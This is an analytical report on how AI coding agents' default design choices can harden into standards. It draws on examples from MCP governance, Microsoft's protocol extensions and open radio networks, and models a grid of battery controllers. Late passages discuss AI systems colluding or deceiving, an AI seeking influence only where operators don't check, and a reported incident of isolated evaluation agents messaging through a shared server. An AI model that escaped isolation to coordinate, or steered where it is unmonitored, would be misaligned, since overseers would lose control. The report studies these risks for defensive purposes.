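A tool that an AI chooses by default becomes a de facto standard only if the AI keeps choosing it long enough for other people to build around it. Prisma lost its place in new Claude Code projects within a few model versions, but GitHub Actions and Stripe rose to 100% with Fable 5. These two are the defaults most likely to last because they are harder to rebuild and much other software already connects to them. A new model also doesn't change existing software. Projects that started with Prisma still have it, just as the installed battery controllers would keep their 60-second delay if the AI's next version used 45 seconds.

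The growing share of hand-written code weakens the position of outside suppliers, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the AI's influence. One example is caches, which store recent results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache in these tests, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of cases. When asked to add caching to one project, Sonnet 4.5 set the stored listings to expire after five minutes, and Fable 5 wrote a cache with a default of 30 seconds. The request didn't specify a duration. If Fable 5 writes similar caches for thousands of companies, the 30 seconds could become as widespread as any popular library's default, but it would be harder to find because there is no product name to search for.

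Some of this hand-written code is easy to replace. In about a third of Fable 5's custom components, the code or the accompanying summary names a product that could take over later. For all 16 caches, that product is Redis. This is good practice and keeps the change small, but it also means the AI has suggested the next supplier before anyone has asked for bids. One error logger has a connection point modelled on a particular company's product, which gives that company an advantage over rivals whose products work differently.

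There is less evidence from real projects than from laboratory tests, and it is less alarming. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that five AI agents had proposed to 1,832 public projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to the project's list of dependencies. The agents' code used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more variety than the laboratory tests had shown.

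The likely explanation is that most real work happens in existing projects, where an agent uses what is already there. Much of the variety therefore comes from the projects rather than the agents. The study suggests that agents rarely replace established tools, though it has no comparison with human programmers. But an agent that uses whatever it finds will also preserve an earlier agent's choices, so the first few decisions in a new project have most of the influence.

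None of these studies shows that AI agents have changed a tool's market share. Twist and Zhang's data end in November 2025, before agents were opening more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests, so a newer count could be quite different. The measurements also cover only software, so the case for battery controllers rests on the general argument alone. That argument applies best to choices that other equipment has to match, such as a message format. A preferred method of estimating the charge inside one module may spread just as widely, but no neighbouring equipment depends on it, so a later buyer can drop it without losing anything.

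### Keeping a default from becoming a standard

The simplest countermeasure is to name the interface in the request. Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions on a set of prompts, many of which were likely to make models replace the user's service with another. Without special instructions, the models did so in about 30% of answers. Telling them to keep the specific service reduced this to 10%. A general request to be fair and objective raised it to about 44%.

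Where possible, a buyer should specify an interface rather than a supplier's product. Telling the AI to use Amazon's storage only replaces its default with another company's service. The buyer can keep the choice of provider open by asking for storage commands that at least three providers accept. For the controllers, the operator would specify the message format and require a recharging delay that the operator can set itself. Such instructions cover only the choices that someone has thought to mention.

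Review can catch some of the others. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 changes to the outside packages that software projects use. AI agents chose versions with publicly known security flaws in 2.46% of cases. On net, the agents' changes slightly worsened security (−98), while people's changes strongly improved it (+1,316). Ordinary tests don't reveal these flaws, because a program with a vulnerable package can still work.

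Checking every new dependency need not take long. At the rate Twist and Zhang found, a reviewer would need to check about one in 78 of the agents' changes. A simple script can list the new dependencies, as well as any services that have disappeared from the code, since people often miss those. Hand-written substitutes need a separate check because they don't appear in the list of dependencies.

Reviewers also need a count across projects, because a 30-second cache looks fine in any single project. If they record what the designer chose wherever a request left the choice open, they can see when the same choice appears for the twentieth time. By Arthur's arithmetic, a lead of 20 offsets only 2 of the 10 units by which the buyer preferred the alternative, so switching is still easy, whereas at a lead of 300 the operator would have to pay people to switch.

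Rotating designers also keeps defaults from becoming standards as quickly. If one AI starts half of the new projects and a second AI with different habits starts the rest, neither AI's defaults gain a steady lead. The second AI should come from another company, because models from the same company can make very similar choices. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to write a feature or use an existing product, and 80% of the time on the exact choice. Agents from different companies also share some habits. For example, Codex and Claude Code both usually wrote their own code to control what each user may do.

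The operator should change designers at the start of a project, since an agent that joins later will mostly follow the existing code. But rotation also forces engineers to maintain several styles of software, and rotating the designers of a message format would leave the operator with controllers that can't exchange messages. The operator should therefore settle the format first and rotate only the designers of the modules that use it.

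## Who controls the interface standard

A message format needs maintenance after the operator has settled it. A new kind of battery may have to report something the old ones never measured, or engineers may find that the rule for a failed sensor doesn't cover every failure. If the company behind the dominant AI decides what to change, it can keep shaping the grid even after the operator has replaced all 320 of its controllers.

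### Who owns a standard and who can steer it

A company, a foundation, a consensus body or a government can own a standard. A foundation is a non-profit that holds the trademark and the money and usually leaves technical decisions to the project's maintainers. A consensus body, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), adopts a text once its participants broadly agree on it.

| Owner | Who can change the standard | Who pays | Usual speed | How a dominant designer can steer it |
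|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its own staff | The company | Weeks or months | Its developer may own the standard outright |
| Foundation | Maintainers, many of whom work for member companies | Members, through fees and staff time | Months | Its developer employs maintainers and supplies the reference code |
| Consensus body | Anyone who can win broad agreement | Mostly the participants' employers | Years | Its developer sends the most drafts and the most people |
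| Government | Officials, often on contractors' advice | Taxpayers | Years, unless the need is urgent | Its developer drafts the text as a contractor, or officials copy what its equipment already does |

Drafting a standard gives a designer influence even in a very open body, because people object more readily to what a draft includes than to what it takes for granted. The IETF has no membership and anyone may take part, but *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of IETF drafts between 2010 and 2019.

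A reference implementation is a working program that shows how to follow a standard, and many developers build on it instead of writing their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI agents to outside tools, has official software kits that serve this purpose. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that the kits passed a start-up command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the settings could run any program. Every server built with the kits inherited this behaviour. Anthropic replied that application developers were responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of this type from starting.

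When a method has many users, a standard's designers may also keep it after finding a better one. MCP's first method for registering programs with a protected server was so hard to implement that researchers found flaws in 96.6% of the servers they tested. The maintainers introduced a replacement in November 2025 but kept the old method as a fallback because so much software already used it.

A dominant designer can also write the conformance tests, which may turn its design habits into requirements, or it can add private extensions. Suppose the battery standard reserves one field for suppliers' own use, and the AI's battery-care modules put a temperature forecast there. If the AI's grid-response modules come to depend on that forecast, a rival's battery-care module can meet the whole standard and still work badly with them.

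### Microsoft's extensions and missing documents

Sun Microsystems designed the programming language Java so that the same program could run on any operating system. Microsoft licensed Java in 1996 and released programming tools with extra commands that worked only on Windows. Some developers used these commands without realising that their programs would no longer run elsewhere. In 2001 a US appeals court held that Microsoft had broken antitrust law by deceiving these developers. But the court did not object to Microsoft's incompatible version of Java itself, partly because it ran programs faster.

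Microsoft next extended Kerberos, an open protocol from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for proving a user's identity, which Windows 2000 adopted. The standard left open much of the content of the protocol's field for authorisation data. Microsoft filled the field with each user's access rights in its own format, which Windows computers then relied on. A rival's server could therefore follow the Kerberos standard completely and still be unable to replace Microsoft's. When Microsoft published its format in 2000, it required readers to treat the format as a trade secret.

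The American antitrust case against Microsoft ended in a settlement that a judge approved in November 2002. It required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows desktop computers used to communicate with its servers. The protocol documentation was so incomplete that the court repeatedly extended this part of the five-year settlement, which expired in May 2011.

The European Commission focused on office servers that handle files, printing and user accounts. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to provide rivals with complete and accurate interface information. The expert monitoring the order found the first documents Microsoft supplied unfit for use. The Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million in 2006 for failing to comply, and €899 million in 2008 for having charged too much for the information, which a court later reduced to €860 million.

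Microsoft lost its main appeal in September 2007 and reduced the price of the documents to a single payment of €10,000. The volunteers behind Samba, a free program that does the work of a Windows server, got access to them that December. Five years later they released a version that could replace Microsoft's server in managing the user accounts of a Windows network.

The European remedy made the server replaceable, but this took more than eight years from the order. Microsoft still controls the interface because it decides what the next version of Windows requires from a server, and Samba's programmers have to follow. AI could probably have written usable interface documentation much faster, but it would not have settled the argument over who could have it and at what price.

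### Open radio networks

Mobile operators tried to avoid this problem by writing the interface standard themselves. A base station has radio units, usually on a mast, and a baseband unit, a computer that processes their signals. Suppliers such as Ericsson and Nokia traditionally sold these as a matched set. In 2018 five large operators, including AT&T and China Mobile, founded the O-RAN Alliance to standardise interfaces such as open fronthaul, which connects the radio to the baseband. Operators could then buy each part from a different company.

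Operators have adopted the open interface much faster than they have begun combining suppliers. Analysys Mason (2026) found that 34% of operators had deployed some form of open radio network by July 2026, up from 10% in 2024. The share using a single supplier rose from 16% to 24% in the last year, while the share combining several suppliers stayed at 8%. Omdia's *Open RAN Operator Survey 2026* (2026) used a stricter question, and only 13% of operators said they were actively deploying the open architecture and interfaces in their production networks. It also found that large multi-supplier networks were uncommon.

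The market research firm Dell'Oro expects multi-supplier networks to make up less than 5% of the market by 2030. Its earlier forecast was 5% to 10%, according to RCR Wireless' *Dell’Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand* (2026). ISE Magazine's *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued* (2026) summarises Dell'Oro's August 2026 report, in which the firm predicts that open fronthaul will become the preferred interface of the major suppliers outside China and that most operators will keep buying radios and basebands from the same company. In 2025 the firm found that the market was becoming more concentrated in several regions, as Microwave Journal reported.

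One reason is that an operator who mixes suppliers has to make their equipment work together. Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026) also mentions uncertain savings and the slow arrival of new radio makers. AT&T, which helped found the alliance, chose Ericsson to lead its open network. Rob Soni, AT&T's vice president of radio technology, defended the deal in Fierce Network's *Is open RAN going to survive, or not?* by pointing out that AT&T can add other suppliers' equipment later.

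That option should help AT&T negotiate even if it never uses it. But the longer one company supplies both the radio and the baseband, the more implicit interfaces are likely to build up between them, and the harder it will be to install another company's radio.

Mixing suppliers can work at large scale. The Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile has 10.2 million subscribers on a multi-supplier network of 350,000 cells and has reported its first annual profit, according to Longform (2026). But Rakuten built its network from scratch, so it had no old equipment to match. For most operators, owning the interface has not been enough to bring in a second designer.

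### How the Model Context Protocol changed hands

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI began to support it in March 2025. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. On its blog, the project presented the move as a way to secure neutrality but told users that little would change (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers still control its technical direction.

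As of early December 2026, MCP has two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers. Both leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky was announced as the second lead in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other six include Peter Alexander of Anthropic, introduced in Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, and people from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI who appeared in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026). In October, Bucknall and colleagues found that all of MCP's leaders worked for the foundation's eight top-tier member companies.

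The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol let the leads veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the leads can propose changes to these rules. A change then needs the approval of the Linux Foundation entity that holds the project and the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers, a group that includes the leads. There are eight core maintainers, so a change needs six votes, and the three or more who work for Anthropic could block it even if everyone else agreed.

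Under the Model Context Protocol's rules on contributors, the project's leads hold their posts for life and choose the successor if one of them leaves. They hold these posts as individuals and are expected to put the project before their employer. A lead who left Anthropic for a rival company would keep their veto, so the rival would then employ the person who held it.

Ordinary changes to the protocol involve more people. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, an author normally has to build a working prototype and persuade a working group to sponsor the proposal. The core maintainers consider the proposal at one of their fortnightly meetings. An accepted proposal becomes final once it has specification text, a reference implementation and, for any change in visible behaviour, a conformance test. According to a November post on the Model Context Protocol blog, new versions will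 appear every March and September from 2027.

By September 2026, 15,976 people from 2,996 organisations had contributed to MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page. These totals don't show how much of the work Anthropic's staff did. They may also include people who worked on older code, since the earliest contribution dates from 2019, five years before MCP existed.

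Other projects give their contributors more power over their leaders. Bucknall and colleagues note that active contributors to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers, elect its steering committee for two-year terms. At PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the lead. During the Agentic AI Foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each also veto amendments to its charter, new projects or an increase in the number of top-tier members.

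Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of misusing this authority, and some of the protocol's history suggests that the leads haven't. Its first official extension, which lets tools show an interactive screen, drew on work by OpenAI and an independent project, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*. In the July 2026 version, the maintainers also removed the sessions on which Anthropic's original design relied, even though tens of thousands of servers were in use. But if the leads had refused this change, the other contributors could not have overruled them. The protocol's licence would have let those contributors copy it and develop it separately, but most of the companies that might have backed them already support MCP.

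### When AI drafts the specification, the code and the tests

People still hold the posts and cast the votes in these organisations, but AI can now do much of the writing. It is hard to tell how much of any standard AI has drafted, and there is little evidence from formal standards bodies. One small sign is that MCP's public files include instructions for using Claude Code to research and draft a proposal, as Open Skill Index's *Modelcontextprotocol draft-sep* shows. The instructions don't show how many authors use them or whether the maintainers accept the results.

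MCP calls for a specification, working code and a test for a proposal, partly because writing each one can expose mistakes in the others. Suppose a sentence in the specification has two reasonable readings, and each author has a 70% chance of choosing the first. If three people independently write the specification, the code and the test, they will all choose the same reading 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the ambiguity will show up the other 63% of the time. If one AI writes all three and reads the sentence consistently, the ambiguity will never show up, even though the proposal will look just as well checked.

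AI also weakens the protection that comes from having many participants. Suppose 40 companies comment on a draft of the battery standard, and 30 of them ask the same AI to review it. If that AI treats a 60-second delay as normal, all 30 companies may overlook it, and the committee will believe that 40 organisations have examined the text. A limit on votes per company wouldn't help, because the companies are separate.

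Review may become a bottleneck too. The MCP core group holds about 26 regular meetings a year, and AI can draft proposals far faster than eight people can consider them. Requiring each proposal to have a sponsor means fewer reach the group, but it also gives sponsors more influence over what the group sees.

On the other hand, AI makes thorough tests and second implementations affordable for standards bodies that used to skip or postpone them.

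### Rules that limit a dominant author

The IETF's best-known safeguard is to ask for two independent implementations of a protocol. Under its 1996 rules, a protocol could advance beyond the first level only after two implementations from different code bases had worked together. Since 2011 the IETF has had only two levels. A Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, while an Internet Standard needs at least two and widespread use. The rule prevents a single program's quirks from becoming the standard, and it exposes passages that only the author understands. But it often comes too late, as with the current version of the encryption protocol TLS, which the IETF published as a Proposed Standard in 2018 and much of the web adopted at that level.

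The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for websites, applied a similar rule more strictly in 2010. It stopped work on Web SQL, a way for browsers to store data, because every interested browser maker had used the same database program, SQLite, which left the standard with only one independent implementation. A standards body should likewise count two implementations as separate only if different AI designers wrote them.

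The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires one reference implementation. In a proposal on testing, its maintainers acknowledge that this establishes only one valid interpretation. Under the new schedule, trial versions of the main software kits arrive six weeks before a release, and the final freeze comes about two weeks after the trial versions. A developer who finds an ambiguity in a trial version has until the freeze to get the text clarified. After that, the core group considers only serious defects.

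The same proposal gives a good argument against having separate authors for the specification and the tests. The specification's author is often best placed to write the tests, because writing them exposes unclear wording while it is still easy to fix. A standards body could let the author write the first tests and then have someone else, using a different AI, write more from the text alone. Any conflict between the two sets would point to an unclear sentence. MCP has a sensible rule that the specification takes precedence over the tests, so a developer can challenge a test that requires something the text doesn't.

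Limits on votes address a cruder kind of influence, which is filling a committee with allies. In 2007 Sweden's standards institute voted on whether Microsoft's document format should become an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the vote, and a Microsoft employee had offered some partners marketing support for taking part. The institute cancelled the result after finding that one company had voted more than once. The IETF limits this kind of influence by having ten randomly drawn volunteers, no more than two from the same employer, choose most of its leaders. For AI-written standards, members should also disclose which AI drafted their comments, so that the committee doesn't mistake 30 comments repeating one AI's opinion for broad support.

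Extension rules should require suppliers to publish an extension before selling products that use it, and to let rivals implement it. They should also require every product to work with its extensions switched off. Such a rule would have made Microsoft's use of Kerberos much less effective. Giving private extensions a special name is not enough. Internet engineers used to mark experimental fields with an "X-" prefix, but many became too common to rename, and in 2012 the IETF advised against the practice.

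Regular reviews give people a chance to remove old choices. Before 2026 the Model Context Protocol had no formal policy for removing features. Large companies told its maintainers that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt", according to the proposal that introduced a policy. Users now get at least 12 months' notice before a feature disappears, the Agentic AI Foundation reports. Battery controllers stay in place much longer than most software, so their users would need more notice. At each review, the standard's owner should ask what would fail without each rule. Once the operator has installed the temperature sensors, nobody would be able to name anything that would fail without the 60-second delay.

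### Why less governance can work better

All of these checks take time, and companies can ignore a standard that is slow to arrive. In the 1980s, governments and major computer makers backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of network protocols that international committees were writing. Its rival, TCP/IP, already worked and was spreading through universities. The OSI committees had to reconcile so many interests that their specifications became very complicated. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the committees were using email over TCP/IP to coordinate their work on OSI, which was meant to replace it. TCP/IP became the standard instead, and the internet still runs on it.

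A single capable author may also write a better standard than a committee. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a good system needs a consistent set of ideas, which is easiest to achieve with one designer or a very small group. A strong AI designer may be able to keep a whole specification consistent, which few committees can do. Strict rules against single authors would sacrifice that advantage. Concentrated leadership can also push through security improvements that nobody wants to pay for first. Website owners, for example, took about two decades to adopt encryption widely, even though the technology was ready by 2000.

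However, the author of a good first draft doesn't need permanent control over it. Google developed QUIC, a faster way to carry web traffic, and had it working at a large scale in its own browser and services before bringing it to the IETF, where other companies could change it before it became a common standard. The IETF published its version in 2021, after five years of work by its QUIC group. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) describes the redesign as significant.

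The history of HTML, the language of web pages, suggests that a standard may need little governance. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group because they disagreed with the World Wide Web Consortium's plans. For years one editor, Ian Hickson, wrote most of the group's specification. The consortium abandoned its own successor to HTML in 2009 and handed control of the HTML standard to the group in 2019. The group can change the text at any time, but a new feature needs support from the makers of at least two browser engines, the programs that turn code into a page.

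A similar arrangement could work for the battery standard. Several grid operators could own it jointly and let an AI draft changes, as long as two controllers from different AI designers passed the tests before a change took effect. But this rule only works if a second designer can supply a controller. Microsoft replaced its own browser engine with Google's in 2020, which left only three major engines. If only one were left, a rule requiring two would either block every new feature or become meaningless.

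## Measuring how much influence remains after replacement

Even with good interface documents, a second designer and an open standards committee, the grid operator may not know whether the dominant AI has less influence than before. The AI's share of the controllers is the easiest figure to report, but it can fall by half while most of the AI's choices stay in place. The operator therefore needs several measurements, repeated every year.

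### What to record

The operator should count controllers by the AI system that designed them, because two suppliers may use the same system. Even in software, where most changes leave a record, the count depends heavily on the method. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million public code repositories, found 28,154 changes under Claude Code's standard account name by November 2025, but 850,157 when it combined several methods of detection. In the census's later data, Claude Code accounted for half of the changes by the AI agents compared (886,122 of 1,772,677). That share covers only work that left detectable traces, and nobody knows how much left none. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a search for "silent adopters", projects that use AI agents without the configuration files that usually reveal them. A finished battery controller may show no trace of its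 designer, so the operator has to rely on what its suppliers disclose.

The number of components replaced each year can be misleading by itself. Suppose 20 of the 400 controllers wear out each year, 16 of them designed by the AI, and the AI wins 80% of the orders for new ones. It loses 16 controllers a year and gains 16, so after 20 years the operator has replaced every controller and the AI's share is still 80%. The operator should therefore record who designed the old component and who designed the new one, and it shouldn't count a software update from the same designer as a replacement.

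Nobody seems to have measured how often one designer's components are replaced by another's, but researchers have studied how soon AI-written code changes. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 open-source repositories. With each pull request weighted equally, lines attributed to AI agents changed at a rate about 17% lower than that of human lines in the same repositories. The result varies with the agent and the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that about a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents' lines, were in folders of code copied from elsewhere. Including those folders raised the share of human lines that changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, which would have made the agents' code look far more durable than human code.

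These studies give no sign that AI-written code is short-lived, so its free choices probably won't disappear through ordinary maintenance. Even when lines do change, that doesn't show that the component has been replaced, because the same AI may have made the change, and a programmer can rewrite every line of a controller's timer and still keep the 60-second delay.

The operator should measure the time and cost of a swap in its own tests, since outside estimates can differ as widely as those for the Air Force's drones did. The figures should include approval, staff training and rollback. Comparing them over the years is especially useful. If swapping ten controllers took six weeks in one test and eleven weeks two years later, under the same interface document, new implicit interfaces may have built up between the tests. A less experienced team could also explain the difference, so the operator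 should record which steps took longer.

The operator also needs to know who wrote each rule in the interface document and each acceptance test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java repositories. About 60% changed tests, whether or not an AI agent had taken part. But within the same repository, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. Pull requests with agent involvement were also more likely than the others to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones.

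If the same happens with controllers, AI will write a growing share of the tests that every later design has to pass. The study doesn't show whether those tests are good or bad. Its human group may also include some AI work, because Milanese and colleagues could identify agents only by the traces they left. Their comparison suggests that designers should be compared at similar sites, because otherwise an AI that supplies mostly new sites will look better on swap cost than one that supplies old ones.

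A record of who approved a choice may be weak evidence that anyone considered it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in 2,807 popular repositories up to July 2025. Only 39.7% drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and of the pull requests that were accepted, 57.7% were accepted within six minutes. The operator could ask reviewers to name the open choices they looked at, and count the rest as the AI's.

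Finally, the operator should check how alike the old and new designs are. It can list the choices that a controller's designer was free to make and count how many the replacement repeats. Suppose the replacement matches the AI's design on 25 of 50 choices, while the other 80 controllers match it on an average of ten. Convention and chance would explain about ten of the matches, and the other 15 suggest copying, shared training data or the use of the same AI. All 25 matter for predicting how the grid will behave, because batteries that recharge together cause the same jump in demand whatever made their controllers alike.

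Many software owners would have no work from different agents to compare. Russo found that only 8.3% of the repositories had received pull requests from more than one of the five AI agents in the data. That share may have risen since, because many more projects now use agents.

### Counting the choices in 400 controllers

Suppose each controller has 50 free choices inside it, such as the recharging delay, and the interface contains another 30, such as the message format. The AI designed 320 controllers, so it made 320 × 50 = 16,000 internal choices. It also made the 30 interface choices, which bind all 400 controllers, including the 80 it didn't design. That adds 400 × 30 = 12,000, for a total of 28,000.

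If the operator replaces *x* of the AI's controllers, and the replacements repeat a share *s* of its choices, the number remaining is:

remaining choices = 50 × (320 − *x* + *s* × *x*) + 12,000

| What the operator does | Inside controllers | In the interface | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 | – |
| Replaces 160 with independent designs | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
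| Replaces 160 with designs that repeat half the choices | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 14% |
| Replaces all 320 with independent designs | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 57% |
| Replaces 160 with independent designs and has others settle 15 interface choices | 8,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 50% |

"Independent" here means that the new designs repeat none of the AI's choices. This overstates the effect of replacement, since some choices will match by chance. Even under this assumption, replacing every controller the AI designed leaves 12,000 of its choices in place. Replacing all 320 with designs that repeat half of the AI's choices leaves 20,000, the same number as replacing 160 with independent designs.

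Each interface choice is counted 400 times, so it adds as much to the count as all the choices inside eight controllers. Having someone else make 15 of these interface choices therefore reduces the count as much as replacing 120 controllers. It could also be far cheaper if the change is only a setting, though a new message format might require updating all 400 sites.

### Where the count misleads

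The count gives every choice equal weight, although some matter more than others. The recharging delay and the colour of a warning light each account for 320 of the 28,000 choices, or about 1%. Suppose 20 of the 50 choices inside each controller concern its status screen. The operator could replace only the screen software, remove 6,400 choices and report a 23% reduction, but 1,600 megawatts of demand would still return in a single second.

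Weights would help, but someone has to choose them, and a supplier could argue for weights that make its share look small. The operator can avoid part of this argument by measuring effects directly where they have a natural unit. For the recharging delay, it can measure the largest number of megawatts that return at the same time.

For choices without such a unit, the operator can calculate the chance that two randomly picked controllers made the same choice. If 320 of 400 controllers wait 60 seconds and the other 80 all differ from them and from each other, that chance is about 64%. After replacement reduces the number of AI-designed controllers from 320 to 160, it is about 16%. This measure doesn't depend on who designed a controller, so it also detects when a second AI makes the same choice.

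The count can include only choices that somebody has found. To estimate how many are missing, the operator can use a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose two engineers separately list the free choices in a controller. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second engineer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that engineer also found 60% of all the choices, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The estimate will be too low if some choices are hard for anyone to notice, or if both engineers relied on the same AI.

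A falling count also doesn't prove that the grid is safer. If the standards committee examines the message format and keeps it, the operator can stop counting the format as the AI's choice, although every controller works as before. The count measures who made the decisions, so the operator has to report it alongside the physical effects.

### The threat of replacement and its use

A buyer can benefit from being able to replace a component even if it never does. If the AI's supplier raises its price or takes too long to fix faults, the operator can start talking to its second designer. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter and leave it so cheaply that even a monopolist has to keep its prices low. A credible threat to switch could save the operator millions of dollars, but the count of choices would still be 28,000.

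Threats to switch suppliers work on a supplier that cares about losing orders and can see what the buyer is judging. Price, response time and reliability are visible, so a threat should improve them. The supplier had no reason to change the recharging delay, because nobody was judging it. Pressure on the visible properties can even make the others worse. A supplier trying to win on response time might have its controllers read the grid's frequency much more often, crowding the data link that other equipment shares.

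The threat also acts mainly on the company behind the AI. Once the company hears a complaint, it can retrain the AI or change its instructions, and the next 320 controllers may all be better. But the threat would give an AI designer that was deliberately seeking influence another reason to seek it only in things the operator doesn't check.

Actually replacing components removes design choices that nobody has noticed as well as those that people complain about. If the operator replaces 160 controllers with independent designs only to save money, the jump in demand also halves, even if no engineer has ever thought about recharging delays. This is the best argument for replacing some components routinely instead of waiting for a fault.

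However, the new designers also make 8,000 choices, and some of those may be worse. The old controllers have also been through years of real disturbances. A sensible compromise is to change designers when equipment wears out. If controllers last 15 years, about 21 of the AI's 320 need replacing each year, and giving those orders to other designers would reduce the AI's total to 160 in seven or eight years. The operator can still replace controllers sooner where it knows a design choice is dangerous.

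Occasional replacement also keeps the threat of switching suppliers believable. A supplier that has won every renewal for ten years may reasonably conclude that the operator won't leave.

### Shared flaws and collusion

The case for several designers is older than AI design. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They called this a monoculture, after the farming term for growing a single crop. They argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but that protection against a worm that can infect every computer of the same kind requires different kinds of computer. They proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or a government, and that Microsoft should publish the interfaces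 of its main components.

Suppose each controller design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker disable every copy. With one design, the grid has a 10% chance of losing all 400 batteries. With two independent designs at 200 sites each, that chance falls to 1%, but the grid has an 18% chance of losing exactly half. The average loss is 40 batteries either way. Using two designs is better if losing 400 batteries at once is more than twice as bad as losing 200, which is likely if the grid can survive the smaller loss. The benefit shrinks when designs share flaws, as programs from different AI models often do.

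A 50% cap would help less with the recharging delay. The AI could still supply 200 controllers, and 1,000 megawatts would return together.

Critics of the 2003 report said that attackers go after whatever is popular. Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes an analyst, Gartenberg, who expected alternatives to become targets as they grew and recalled that Macintosh users had regular virus problems when Apple's market share was larger. That is a good reason to expect attacks on a second design too, but an attacker who wants to disable the whole grid still has to find a flaw in each design.

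Replaceable components raise a more serious problem, because they depend on a common interface. Geer and colleagues wanted a ban on monoculture and standards that let different systems work together. If the message format has a flaw, or every designer starts from the same reference code, one attack can reach all 400 controllers, however many companies made them. The 50% cap should therefore apply to shared code as well as finished products. It can't apply to the message format, which only works if everyone uses it, so the format needs more security testing than any single controller.

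Some diversity is possible without a second designer. In March 2006 Microsoft announced plans to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, and Geer felt vindicated, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An AI designer could likewise vary the recharging delay across its own controllers. This costs much less than replacing controllers, but it works only for choices the designer deliberately varies.

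Geer and colleagues assumed that flaws were accidental, whereas Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, considered AI systems that might deliberately deceive people, and asked what would stop several of them from colluding. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument and adds newer comments, collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can succeed even if some don't join in. It is harder among many systems with different histories and conflicting objectives, especially if they can exchange little information and any one of them can ruin the plan. Drexler therefore proposes having some AI systems suggest answers and others look for faults in those answers, so that people could get trustworthy results from systems they don't trust individually.

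This supports using a second AI as a critic. If the dominant AI proposes an interface and four AI systems from other developers examine it, only one of them has to point out the recharging delay. Using a second AI only as a supplier gives weaker protection, because the dominant AI's controllers can harm the grid without being at every site. With its controllers at only 160 sites, 800 megawatts still return together. An operator with a small budget for diversity should probably fund design reviews before buying parts from other designers.

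Drexler acknowledges the familiar objection that superintelligent systems would find ways to cooperate despite such checks. They might not even need to communicate if each can predict what the others will do. Preventing communication is also difficult in practice. Russo describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, meant to work in isolation inside an OpenAI evaluation, exchanged messages through a server that supplied their software. All of these agents were in one company's evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence about AI systems with different developers and conflicting goals. It still suggests that operators should treat any shared link between controllers, including fields reserved for suppliers' own use, as a possible channel for coordination.

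For replaceable components, though, the main weakness of Drexler's argument is that cumulative influence doesn't require collusion. Five AI systems that have never communicated can all choose 60 seconds, and all five may overlook that choice in a review.

### Human influence and the seizure of power

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kulveit and colleagues' (2025) account of gradual disempowerment, a danger that involves neither attackers nor collusion. In this account, AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another. Companies and governments then rely less on people, and human influence over the economy, culture and politics erodes until institutions no longer serve human interests.

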